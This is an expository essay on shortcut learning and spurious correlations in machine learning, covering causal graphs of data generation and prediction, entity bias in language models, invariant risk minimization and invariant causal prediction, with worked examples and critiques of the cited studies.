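# Invariant prediction and causal models of data generation as remedies for learned shortcuts, from vision to language models

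## Shortcuts, changing distributions and causal graphs

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that a model uses because it predicts the label (the correct answer) in the training data, even though the relation between cue and label does not hold in general. A model that depends on shortcuts can perform very well on familiar data and then fail when conditions change. Some researchers try to prevent this by cleaning the training data or giving harder examples more weight. Others use causal reasoning. They model how the data came about and keep only the relations between input and label that stay the same across settings. Econometricians worked out some of the underlying ideas decades before deep learning. Machine-learning researchers have since tested these ideas mostly on images and tables, and it is still unclear whether they help language models.

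The standard illustration is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, so the background matches the animal in most training pictures, but a few show a cow on a beach or a camel on grass. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used the case as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes how a model could label every training picture correctly without learning what a cow looks like. It labels mostly green pictures "cow" and mostly beige ones "camel", and it memorizes the labels of the few exceptions. On new pictures, it still gets cows on grass right but gets cows on beaches wrong, because the labels it memorized apply only to the training pictures.

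That classifier is hypothetical, but in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a few real photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

The background in these pictures is an attribute, meaning a property of an example that does not cause its label. The correlation between green backgrounds and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, and the shortcut is the model's use of it. Despite the name, this correlation is real in the training pictures and helps predict the labels of more pictures of the same kind. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

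### Why ordinary training and testing miss the problem

Most models come out of empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means choosing the function $f$ with the smallest average loss over the pooled training data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write the quantity as

$$R_{\text{emp}}[f] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $m$ the number of examples and $c$ the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nothing in this average separates grass from the shape of a cow, if both lower the loss. There is a solid theory of when ERM works: with enough examples and a sufficiently restricted set of candidate functions, the error on new examples will, with high probability, not exceed the training error by much. But the theorem assumes that old and new examples are independent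 draws from one and the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). It offers no guarantee for a beach.

The usual check on a trained model rests on the same assumption. Developers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test pictures have the same share of cows on grass as the training pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. All three also pass a test on held-out pictures of the same kind, so such a test can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position,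 and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and class.

Beery and colleagues measured how much testing on data from the training source can understate error in realistic conditions. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, at 20 places in the American Southwest. A network trained on ten of these places misclassified 19.06% of pictures taken there on other days. It misclassified 41.04% at nine places absent from the training data, although these were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species. Background is only part of the explanation. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, both error rates fell, but the rate at new places (19.56%) was still more than twice the rate at familiar places (8.14%). Lighting, camera type and viewing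 angle also differ from place to place, and cropping does not remove those differences.

The same thing can happen where mistakes are more serious. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. Text has shortcuts too. In their review, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) report that language models take negation words as a sign of contradiction.

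Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is performance on data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. Studying it requires tracking where the data came from. An environment is a source or setting of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital or one camera. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine pictures from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pastures in the first and 90% in the second. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which hints that the link is spurious. Pooling and shuffling the pictures, as is common practice, removes this hint. For example, the makers of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that training and test data would resemble each other, which discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

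Arjovsky and colleagues set the target as low error in the worst environment:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^{e}(f).$$

Here $R^{e}(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains all the environments that could arise, including unobserved ones. No method can meet this standard if anything may differ in a new environment, so one needs an assumption about what can change and what cannot. Causal models are one way to state such an assumption.

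### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a directed graph of variables together with an equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. A three-variable model from Arjovsky and colleagues is enough to show how it works:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. Let $X_1$ be a patient's exposure to some toxin (measured relative to the average), $Y$ the severity of the resulting illness and $X_2$ the reading of a diagnostic instrument. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment, as in a computer program, so severity determines the reading and not the reverse, even though an ordinary equation could be solved either way.

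The causal direction matters when someone intervenes on the system. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for instance by fixing a variable at a constant, and leaves the others unchanged. In the graph, fixing a variable removes every arrow that points into it. Tampering with the instrument changes $X_2$ but not the severity, whereas reducing the exposure $X_1$ lowers the severity. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait of an organism. Gene A directly causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it, so knocking out gene A reduces the trait and knocking out gene B has no effect on it. Passively measuring one gene and the trait, however many times, would not reveal which case applies.

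The shared cause in the gene B example is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlated. A well-known example is the number of storks in a country, which predicts its birth rate reasonably well. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, suggest economic development as a possible cause of both. If so, adding storks would not raise the birth rate. The correlation can still be used for prediction as long as nothing disturbs the conditions that produced it.

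A collider is the opposite arrangement, a common effect of two variables. It produces no correlation between them until someone conditions on it, that is, looks only at cases in which the common effect takes a particular value. For example, if two fair coins are tossed independently, the four outcomes (heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails) each have probability 1/4, and knowing one coin doesn't help in guessing the other. If someone records only the tosses with at least one head, tails–tails drops out and the remaining outcomes each have probability 1/3. In a recorded toss, the second coin is certain to be heads if the first is tails, but has only a 1/2 probability of being heads if the first is heads. The recorded coins have a correlation of −1/2, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. The rule for keeping tosses created this correlation, and any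 dataset with a condition for entry can acquire correlations in the same way.

For larger graphs, d-separation (the "d" is for "directional") gives a general rule for reading off which variables are independent. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial adapted from Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, explains the rule in terms of paths. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider on a path blocks it, and so does conditioning on any other variable along the path. Conditioning on a collider, or on one of its effects, removes the block at that point. Two variables are d-separated, given the variables one conditions on, if every path between them is blocked. In the model above, exposure $X_1$ and reading $X_2$ depend on each other through $Y$. Conditioning on $Y$ d-separates them, so among patients with equally severe illness, past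 exposure does not further help predict the reading. If the noise terms are independent, d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data.

Inference from data back to the graph is weaker. The reversed chain $X_1 \leftarrow Y \leftarrow X_2$ implies the same independence as the original, so independence tests cannot distinguish the two. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, further assumptions, or data from more than one environment.

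### The stability of mechanisms

Data from several environments are informative only if something stays the same while the rest changes. The causal proposal is that mechanisms can stay the same, where a mechanism is the equation that produces a variable from its direct causes. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so the joint distribution of altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$ may differ considerably between them. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both, so $P(T \mid A)$, the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, should be nearly the same. $P(A \mid T)$ is not stable in this way, because it depends on how many high-altitude stations a country has.

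The three-variable model illustrates how much this matters for prediction. Suppose two environments differ only in the noise, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ in the first and $\sigma^2 = 20$ in the second, and we fit a linear rule to predict the severity $Y$.

| Inputs to the rule | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
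| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule that uses the cause alone has the same weight in both environments, but ERM would not choose it. Trained on an equal mix of the two environments, ERM gives the instrument reading a weight of 15/16 and the exposure 1/16. The instrument works in both training environments, so the ERM rule is much more accurate in each than the stable rule based on exposure alone. Its mean squared error on the mix is about 0.94, against 15 for the stable rule. But if the instrument breaks and always shows one million, the ERM rule predicts a severity of roughly 937,500 for every patient, while the stable rule works as well as it did before.

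The scope of the argument depends on which changes are allowed. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that preserves the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes and keeps the noise in $Y$ within bounds. They state that the predictor that uses only the direct causes of $Y$ has the lowest worst-case error across all such environments. Their training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), is designed to find such a predictor from a handful of environments.

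All of this depends on an old assumption about the world, that causal mechanisms are stable. The economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed in early work that changing one structural equation leaves the others as they were, and the historian of economics Kevin Hoover credits Herbert Simon with the related criterion that the true causal order is the one that survives the right sort of intervention. Schölkopf and colleagues state a modern version as an explicit hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, while the rest stay the same. Stability can still fail for the mechanism a predictor relies on. If a hospital adopts a new definition of pneumonia, the relation between a patient's lungs and the label changes, and a predictor built on the direct causes goes wrong along with all the others.

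Photographs add a further difficulty because the measured inputs are pixels, which do not cause one another. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the causal relations hold between the things photographed, so a method has to recover something like "animal shape" and "background" from the pixels before it can test which of them has a stable relation to the label.

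## Two causal graphs of one bias: how the data arose and how the model predicts

The causal graphs in the previous section describe the world, such as how exposure to a toxin causes illness or how altitude affects temperature. To explain why a language model gives a biased answer, researchers can also draw a graph of the model. A data-generation graph shows how inputs and labels arose in the world and how people collected them, while a prediction graph shows what a trained model's output depends on. The two graphs can use the same letters and still mean different things. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) object that earlier causal studies of bias in language models generally drew prediction graphs, which vary from model to model. They want to start the analysis from the data-generation process, which they take to be invariant.

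### How the model predicts

As an example of the earlier approach, Gui and Ji cite a study of entity bias, the tendency of a model to answer from what it has memorized about a named person or company and disregard the text in front of it. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether the relation between Gates and Microsoft in this context was "founder" or "visitor". GPT-3.5 answered "founder". Gates did found Microsoft, but the sentence describes a visit.

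Their graph is

$$X \to Y \leftarrow E,$$

where $X$ is the input text, $E$ the entities named in it and $Y$ the label. They explain the two arrows by what language models rely on, namely useful information from the whole text and biasing information from particular names, so this is a prediction graph. (Names are part of the text, so the graph is easiest to read if $X$ stands for the rest of the sentence.)

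A third arrow connects $X$ and $E$, and Wang and colleagues leave its direction open. The writer may have started from the entity and built the context around it, or the other way round. Observed data cannot decide between these, because the same joint distribution factorizes both ways:

$$P(X)\,P(E \mid X)\,P(Y \mid X, E) = P(E)\,P(X \mid E)\,P(Y \mid X, E).$$

If the arrow runs from $E$ to $X$, the names are a confounder. If it runs from $X$ to $E$, they are a mediator, a variable that carries part of the effect of $X$ on $Y$. In both cases Wang and colleagues propose to remove the bias by averaging over names:

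$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{E} P(Y \mid X, E)\,P(E).$$

The notation $do(X)$ means that someone sets $X$ by intervention rather than observing it. The formula weights each name by how common it is overall, not by how often it appears with this text. For the sentence about Building 99, one would average the model's answers over many people and companies, so the memory that Gates founded Microsoft would count for very little.

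This step has a gap, because two graphs that fit the same data can still imply different effects of an intervention. If names are a confounder, the formula gives the effect of changing the text. If they are a mediator and there is no other confounder, the effect of changing the text is $P(Y \mid X)$, and the formula leaves out any effect that passes through the names. Leaving that out may be what one wants when the aim is to remove entity bias, but the justification for the formula is then that aim, not the equivalence of the two factorizations.

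Averaging over all possible names would be impractical, so Wang and colleagues modify the input layer, which turns each piece of a word into a vector. They reason that later layers cannot pick up a spurious feature that never reaches them. During training they replace the vector of each piece of a name with a random point in the region spanned by it and its three nearest neighbours, and at test time they use the centre of that region. If the neighbours of "Bill Gates" are people like Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, this mixing preserves the information that he is a person but weakens the information that he founded Microsoft.

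They tested this on two tasks. In relation extraction, a model names the relation between two entities in a sentence and is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. In reading comprehension, a model answers questions about a passage and is scored by the percentage of its answers that exactly match the reference answer. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, they substituted names or answers in the data.

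| Method | Relation extraction, in-distribution | Relation extraction, OOD | Reading comprehension, in-distribution | Reading comprehension, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Masking the names | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Substituting random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Mixing with similar names (Wang and colleagues) | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

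The method gained 5.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning on out-of-distribution (OOD) relation extraction and 9.1 points on OOD reading comprehension, and it lost little on familiar data. The OOD tests differ from the training data mainly in their names, which is the change the method was built for, so the gains are evidence that the models rely less on names, not that they are more robust in general. The models, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, are small by current standards.

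GPT-3.5's weights were not accessible, so Wang and colleagues intervened on it through the prompt. They replaced each name with a placeholder and defined the placeholder by a short list containing the original name and two similar ones. In the example about Building 99, GPT-3.5 then answered "visitor". On reading comprehension with passages that contradicted what the model had memorized, this prompt beat the best competing one by up to 20.5 points.

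### How the data arose

Gui and Ji draw a different graph, for reasoning questions:

$$E \to X \leftarrow S \to Y.$$

$X$ is again the prompt. $E$ now stands for events ("the alarm is set") as well as entities ("alarm"), or more generally for anything in the question that doesn't affect its logic. $S$ is the logical structure of the question, which nobody observes directly, and $Y$ is the answer and the reasoning that leads to it.

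One of their sample questions concerns a husband, a wife and an alarm clock. The alarm rings with a probability of 42% if the husband does not set it and 51% if he does. The question is whether setting the alarm makes it more likely to ring. It does, because 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09 is positive. The numbers and the causal relations among the three belong to $S$, and they determine the answer. The husband and the alarm clock belong to $E$, and replacing them with fertilizer and tomatoes would not change the answer, so there is no arrow from $E$ to $Y$. There is also no arrow from $X$ to $Y$, because the wording of the question and its answer both come from the same underlying structure.

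The sentence about Gates fits this graph too. $E$ contains the names, and $S$ is what the sentence asserts (a person went to a company's building). The data-generation graph has no arrow from the names to the label, because the label "visitor" follows from $S$ alone. The prediction graph does have that arrow, because GPT-3.5 used the names.

Gui and Ji attribute the correlation between names and answers in training data to selection when people collect the data. In their graph, the prompt is a collider between $E$ and $S$. Selection made the recorded coin tosses in the previous section dependent in the same way. People write down the combinations of names and claims they find true or interesting, so corpora do not contain every combination equally often.

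Suppose a training corpus has 100 sentences that mention Gates and Microsoft. In 80 of them he founded the company, and in 20 he visited one of its buildings. A rule that uses only the names and always answers "founder" is right 80% of the time. In a collection of travel reports with 10 sentences about founding and 90 about visits, the same rule is right 10% of the time. But in both collections, "visitor" is the right label for every sentence that says he visited.

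Gui and Ji express this in an equation. Since $Y$ depends on nothing but $S$ in their graph, the prediction from the prompt breaks up as

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{e,s} P(Y \mid s)\,P(s \mid X)\,P(e \mid X, s).$$

They call the first factor invariant and locate the bias in the last one, which links names to structure. The algebra does not quite support that. For any fixed $s$, the last factor sums to 1 over all values of $e$ and drops out, which leaves

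$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{s} P(Y \mid s)\,P(s \mid X).$$

The bias must therefore enter through $P(s \mid X)$, the step from the wording to the logical structure. A reader who fully understands the sentence doesn't need the names to tell what it asserts, but a model that understands it imperfectly does better by using them, as long as new data have the same mix of names and claims as the training data. Gui and Ji's main claim still holds after this correction, since $P(Y \mid s)$ is still the stable part.

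### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for starting from data generation has three premises and a conclusion. Gui and Ji do not set it out in these steps, and they take the third premise from earlier work.

1. A prediction graph describes one trained model, and further training can change it.
2. The relation between structure and answer, $P(Y \mid S)$, stays fixed when the distribution changes.
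3. The right remedy for a spurious correlation depends on how the correlation arose.
4. Therefore, an analysis that aims at a remedy for new distributions should start from data generation.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025, *Correlation or Causation*) provide direct experimental evidence for the first premise. They measured which causal graph links a model's instruction, written reasoning and final answer. To test for an arrow from reasoning to answer, they replaced the reasoning with random reasoning and checked whether accuracy fell significantly. To test for an arrow from instruction to answer, they added a misleading hint ("I think the answer is…", followed by a wrong answer) and left the reasoning unchanged. In the graph they consider ideal, the answer depends on the reasoning, and the hint has no effect of its own.

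Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, had the ideal graph on one of six arithmetic and logic tasks. Fu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, and the count rose to two tasks after 200 steps, three after 1,000 and four after 2,000. Among three versions of another small model, Mistral-7B, the base version had the ideal graph on three tasks, the supervised fine-tuned version had it on none, and the preference-trained version had it on one.

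The graph can also differ between tasks for the same model. When GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers, random reasoning cut its accuracy from 0.816 to 0.040, while the misleading hint did not lower it. When it added nine-digit numbers, random reasoning made almost no difference, but the hint cut accuracy from 0.998 to 0.826.

Some of these changes may be noise. Fu and colleagues draw an arrow only if an effect is statistically significant, and effects are harder to detect in a model that gets few answers right, because an intervention has few correct answers to change. The Mistral models answered only about 30% of questions correctly, and in one case a relative effect of 60% was not enough for an arrow. The Qwen base model went from zero ideal graphs to one, back to zero and then to two as training continued. The steadier rise in the instruction-tuned model is better evidence of a real change,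 and the contrast between GPT-4's two arithmetic tasks is too large for the significance threshold to explain.

Models can differ in this way even when they learn from the same data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten surface cues, such as negation words and word overlap, that correlate with a label. They had another language model rewrite examples to remove a cue without changing the relation between the sentences, and measured how far each trained model's probability for the associated label fell. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six.

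One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were about ten times as high with this cue as without it (an odds ratio of 10.01), but neither model used it. The word "never" alone has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. The rewriting often removed several cues at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each cue. This would lead the researchers to overcount the cues in use rather than undercount them.

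The first premise holds for any prediction graph specific enough to be informative. A defender of prediction graphs could object that $X \to Y \leftarrow E$ fits any language model, and that training only changes the strength of each arrow. That is true, but because the graph fits every model, we cannot use it to determine whether a particular model has the bias, or how badly.

The second premise is close to true by definition for logic puzzles. If $S$ contains everything that bears on the answer, changing the names cannot alter the relation between $S$ and the answer. But Gui and Ji include the written reasoning in $Y$ word for word, and reasoning about a husband and an alarm clock mentions both. So the names do affect $Y$, and the graph is correct only for the final answer, or for the reasoning after the names are replaced with symbols.

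Outside logic, the premise that $P(Y \mid S)$ is stable is an assumption about the world. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the corresponding assumption for classification in general. They assume that $P(Y \mid X_c)$, where $X_c$ are the features that cause the label, stays the same across distributions because causal mechanisms are stable. For a label like "toxic comment", this requires annotators in different places and years to apply the same standard to the same words. Even if $P(Y \mid S)$ is stable, a model can still predict poorly, because it must first recover $S$ from the text, and a new style of writing can make that harder without changing the logic.

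The third premise also comes from Kaur and colleagues. An attribute may correlate with a label because the label affects the attribute, the two share a common cause, or someone selected the data in a way that links them. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint on what a model learns is right for all of these cases. This is the strongest of the three premises because it rests on a theorem, although the theorem covers only the kinds of graph they consider.

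The conclusion follows if the goal is to decide which correlations a model should stop using. A prediction graph can show that a model uses a cue, but not whether using it is a mistake. In Ravuru and Srivastava's work on film reviews, the words they found had an average odds ratio of about 5 for the sentiment label, well above the figure for "never" in MNLI. Yet these words are not a shortcut, because reviewers use them to express the opinion that the label records. A negation word in MNLI can correlate with contradiction even though it is logically independent of whether one sentence contradicts the other. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the texts and labels were produced.

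The conclusion is weaker as a criticism of Wang and colleagues' remedy. They started from a prediction graph and Gui and Ji from a data-generation graph, but both groups replace names in the input, Gui and Ji with random letters before fine-tuning. The two graphs led to much the same intervention, and the main practical difference is how much information about the name remains.

### When the bias is already inside the model

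Someone who downloads a pretrained model cannot change how its training text was produced. The bias is now in the weights, and knowing the data is not enough to determine what a particular model learned from it, as the difference between BERT and RoBERTa shows. On this view, an analysis of bias in an existing model has to examine the model itself.

Gui and Ji partly concede this. For a model already trained on such data, they add an unobserved confounder $U$ to their graph, a common cause of names and answer that represents the correlations inherited from pretraining. $U$ is a property of the model and corresponds to nothing in how a new question is written, so the extended graph mixes data generation with prediction. Their method also assumes that a large pretrained model can pick out the events in a question with negligible bias. This is also a claim about models, and it may not hold for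 every model.

In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar $U$ in a graph that is entirely about prediction. They draw an arrow from the prompt to the model's answer and add $U$ as an unobserved common cause of both, representing bias from pretraining. Since they cannot measure $U$, they use front-door adjustment, which estimates how the prompt affects the written reasoning and how the reasoning affects the answer, and then combines the two. This works only if the prompt affects the answer entirely through the reasoning and $U$ does not affect the reasoning directly. Zhang and colleagues leave out any link between $U$ and the reasoning to keep the graph simple.

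The other condition is also doubtful for many models. Fu and colleagues tested five language models, none specially trained for reasoning, on six tasks each. In 14 of the 30 combinations, random reasoning did not significantly change accuracy. Where the reasoning has little influence on the answer, the prompt's effect on the answer cannot pass entirely through it.

Putting a confounder into a graph of a finished model raises a deeper problem. Once the weights are fixed, the output depends only on the prompt and on random sampling. Whoever types the prompt sets $X$, so $P(A \mid X)$ and $P(A \mid do(X))$ are the same for the model's answer $A$, and nothing inside the model can confound $X$ and $A$. The model may well respond badly to names, but the fault is then in the function it computes. Names and answers can have a common cause only in a population of texts, such as the one the model learned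 from. $U$ therefore makes sense as shorthand for the training data, and explaining it requires explaining how those data arose.

The objection is still right about diagnosis, since one has to test a model to learn which shortcuts it uses. Ravuru and Srivastava have a little evidence on how much such tests improve a remedy. They retrained the last layer of BERT on online comments labelled for toxicity, using groups of comments balanced for the cues they had found. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 58.97% to 70.67% when they balanced for all ten cues that passed their statistical tests on the data, and to 71.84% when they kept only the nine that BERT demonstrably used one at a time. The extra gain from dropping one cue is smaller than the variation between training runs, and RoBERTa showed no consistent gain. But with only one cue dropped, the comparison is little evidence about cases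 in which a model ignores half of the cues in the data.

### How networks learn from the data

In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, from work on images. They argue that graphs of data generation overlook how a network learns its representation, so conclusions about one process may not hold for the other. Their own graph of the learning process has arrows from the image to the features the network extracts, whereas a data-generation graph has arrows from the digit and its colour to the image.

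Qin and colleagues' main example is a biased version of ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, 90% of the zeros are red and 10% are green, and the proportions are reversed for the ones. They consider two explanations for the link between colour and label. It could be a fork, in which a common cause (the rule for colouring digits) determines both. Or it could be a collider, in which colour and label both feed into the learned representation, and conditioning on that representation makes them dependent.

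They argue for the collider by elimination. If the link were a fork, the effect of digit shape on the label would be unconfounded, and they prove that features learned under this condition have the same relation to the label in every setting. But when they trained a network by ERM on the biased images and tested it on unbiased ones, its accuracy fell sharply, so they reject the fork.

This inference does not work because their theorem is about a predictor that uses only the invariant features, whereas ERM can also use colour, which lowers its training error here. We would expect the same drop in accuracy if a colouring rule produced the correlation and the network then relied on it. Besides, 90% of the zeros were red before anyone trained a network on them, so the learned representation cannot explain why colour and label are correlated in the data.

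Their remedy weights each training image by one divided by the estimated probability of its shape features given its colour features, so that rare combinations such as green zeros count for more. Adding this weighting to two existing methods, along with extra training images made by mixing parts of pictures, raised average accuracy on six image datasets from 72.3% to 73.4% for one and from 74.0% to 74.8% for the other. These small gains are not evidence for the collider over the fork, because this kind of weighting weakens the correlation between shape and colour however it arose.

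The general point behind the objection still holds. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position, although shape would have worked as well. A graph of how the pictures were generated would not have predicted this, because it leaves out the network and how training works, and which feature the network learns depends on both.

Qin and colleagues also support the third premise, perhaps unintentionally, when they warn that adjusting for the wrong variable creates bias. In their graph of the fork, colour has two causes, the image and the colouring rule, so conditioning on colour would open a path between digit shape and label. Under the collider, conditioning on colour is correct. If that is right, nobody can choose the adjustment without first deciding how the correlation arose.

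### What a wrong data-generation graph costs

All of this assumes that the data-generation graph is correct, which the data alone often cannot show. Wang and colleagues make this point about the arrow between text and names, and Kaur and colleagues make a similar one about attributes and labels. Statistical tests can show whether the label affects the attribute, the two have a common cause, or selection links them, but only under special conditions. In Kaur and colleagues' general case, someone has to supply the answer from background knowledge.

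Applying the wrong graph can lead to a remedy that hurts performance, as Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest. A researcher who applied Gui and Ji's graph to relation extraction, treating names as irrelevant to the label, would naturally mask them. In the table above, masking lowered the in-distribution score from 71.1 to 61.4 and did not raise the OOD score (61.9, against 62.3 for ordinary fine-tuning). With GPT-3.5, placeholders without definitions removed every trace of memorized answers, but the F1 score fell to 37.9, compared with 71.8 when the prompt defined them.

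Names carry information that relation extraction needs. A model cannot choose between the relations "born in city" and "born in country" without knowing whether the place is a city or a country, and often only the name reveals that. For this task, part of what a name conveys belongs in $S$. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may suppress useful context in tasks that require understanding a text. Their graph suits puzzles in which the names are arbitrary by design, and researchers must decide again for each new task what counts as a mere name.

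Kaur and colleagues reply that the required knowledge is usually modest. For the common kinds of shift they study, one needs to know only how each attribute relates to the label, not the full graph, and people who know the data can often tell. In medical imaging, for instance, hospitals stain slides in different ways, and it is reasonable to treat the staining method as independent of the disease. This reply is convincing for a dataset with a few recorded attributes, but it is harder to apply to the text used to pretrain a language model, which has countless authors and no list of attributes.

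Anyone with access to a model can test a graph of how it predicts by experiment. Wang and colleagues, for example, changed only the prompt to test whether names were driving GPT-3.5's answer. A graph of how the data arose can't be tested this way, because nobody can change the names and have the corpus written again. The nearest substitute is existing data from several sources, where the link between names and answers differs from one source to another.

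## Invariant prediction: finding causes by what stays the same

With data from several environments, a researcher can look for the causes of a label without first drawing a causal graph. If causal mechanisms stay the same across environments, then relations that stay the same are candidates for causal ones. Invariant prediction is the search for such relations. Statisticians first searched for them in tables of measured variables, by testing one set of variables after another. Machine-learning researchers then built the idea into the training of neural networks.

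### Testing every subset of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced the statistical version, invariant causal prediction (ICP). They start with a target $Y$ and a list of candidate predictors $X$, measured in several environments. They assume that some set $S^*$ of the predictors satisfies, in every environment $e$,

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e.$$

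Here $\mu$ is a constant, and the coefficients $\gamma^*$ are nonzero only for predictors in $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those predictors and has the same distribution in every environment. The predictors may have any distribution, which may change from one environment to another.

A separate result is needed to connect this assumption to causes. In a linear structural causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$ and no hidden variable confounds $Y$ with its causes. This result holds even if we don't know which variables the interventions changed.

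The procedure has three steps.

1. For a subset $S$ of the predictors, regress $Y$ on $S$ and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the errors of the fit) are the same in all environments. Reject the subset if the test finds a difference at significance level $\alpha$, for instance 5%.
2. Do this for every subset, including the empty one, for which the test simply compares the distribution of $Y$ between environments.
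3. Output the intersection of the accepted subsets, that is, the predictors that belong to all of them.

The intersection is necessary because several subsets can pass. In the earlier example, exposure to a toxin ($X_1$) causes illness of severity $Y$, which determines an instrument's reading ($X_2$). Suppose that in one environment the exposure, the noise in severity and the noise in the instrument all have variance 1, and that a second environment differs in one respect. With unlimited data, the tests would give the following results.

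| Subset | Exposure has variance 9 | Instrument noise has variance 4 | Noise in severity has variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| $X_1$ | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| $X_2$ | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Output of ICP | $X_1$ | nothing | nothing |

When only the spread of exposure changes, the regression on both inputs passes the test, with both weights equal to 0.5 in each environment. So invariance across these two environments does not rule out the reading as a cause. But the two accepted subsets are exposure alone and exposure with the reading, so their intersection contains only exposure.

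ICP comes with a guarantee. If $\hat{S}$ is its output, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof depends only on the test of $S^*$. If that test accepts $S^*$, the intersection cannot contain anything outside $S^*$, and a valid test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. There is therefore no need to correct for the number of subsets, which can be large. In one application, Peters and colleagues asked which of 13 attributes of American high-school pupils influence whether they later get a bachelor's degree. The two environments were pupils living near a four-year college and pupils living farther away. The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets. The confidence intervals, which cover the estimates from all accepted subsets, excluded zero for only two attributes, the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree.

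### Why the answer can be empty

The guarantee limits false discoveries but not missed causes, so a procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. ICP itself often returns the empty set.

One reason is that the environments may not differ in a way that affects $Y$. In the table, a noisier instrument does not change the distribution of severity. The empty subset then passes, so the intersection of all passing subsets is empty. The same happens with data from a single environment, so ICP yields no causal conclusions there.

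Two accepted subsets may also have no variables in common. If a dataset contains two nearly identical measures of exposure, each may pass the invariance test without the other, in which case ICP will return neither.

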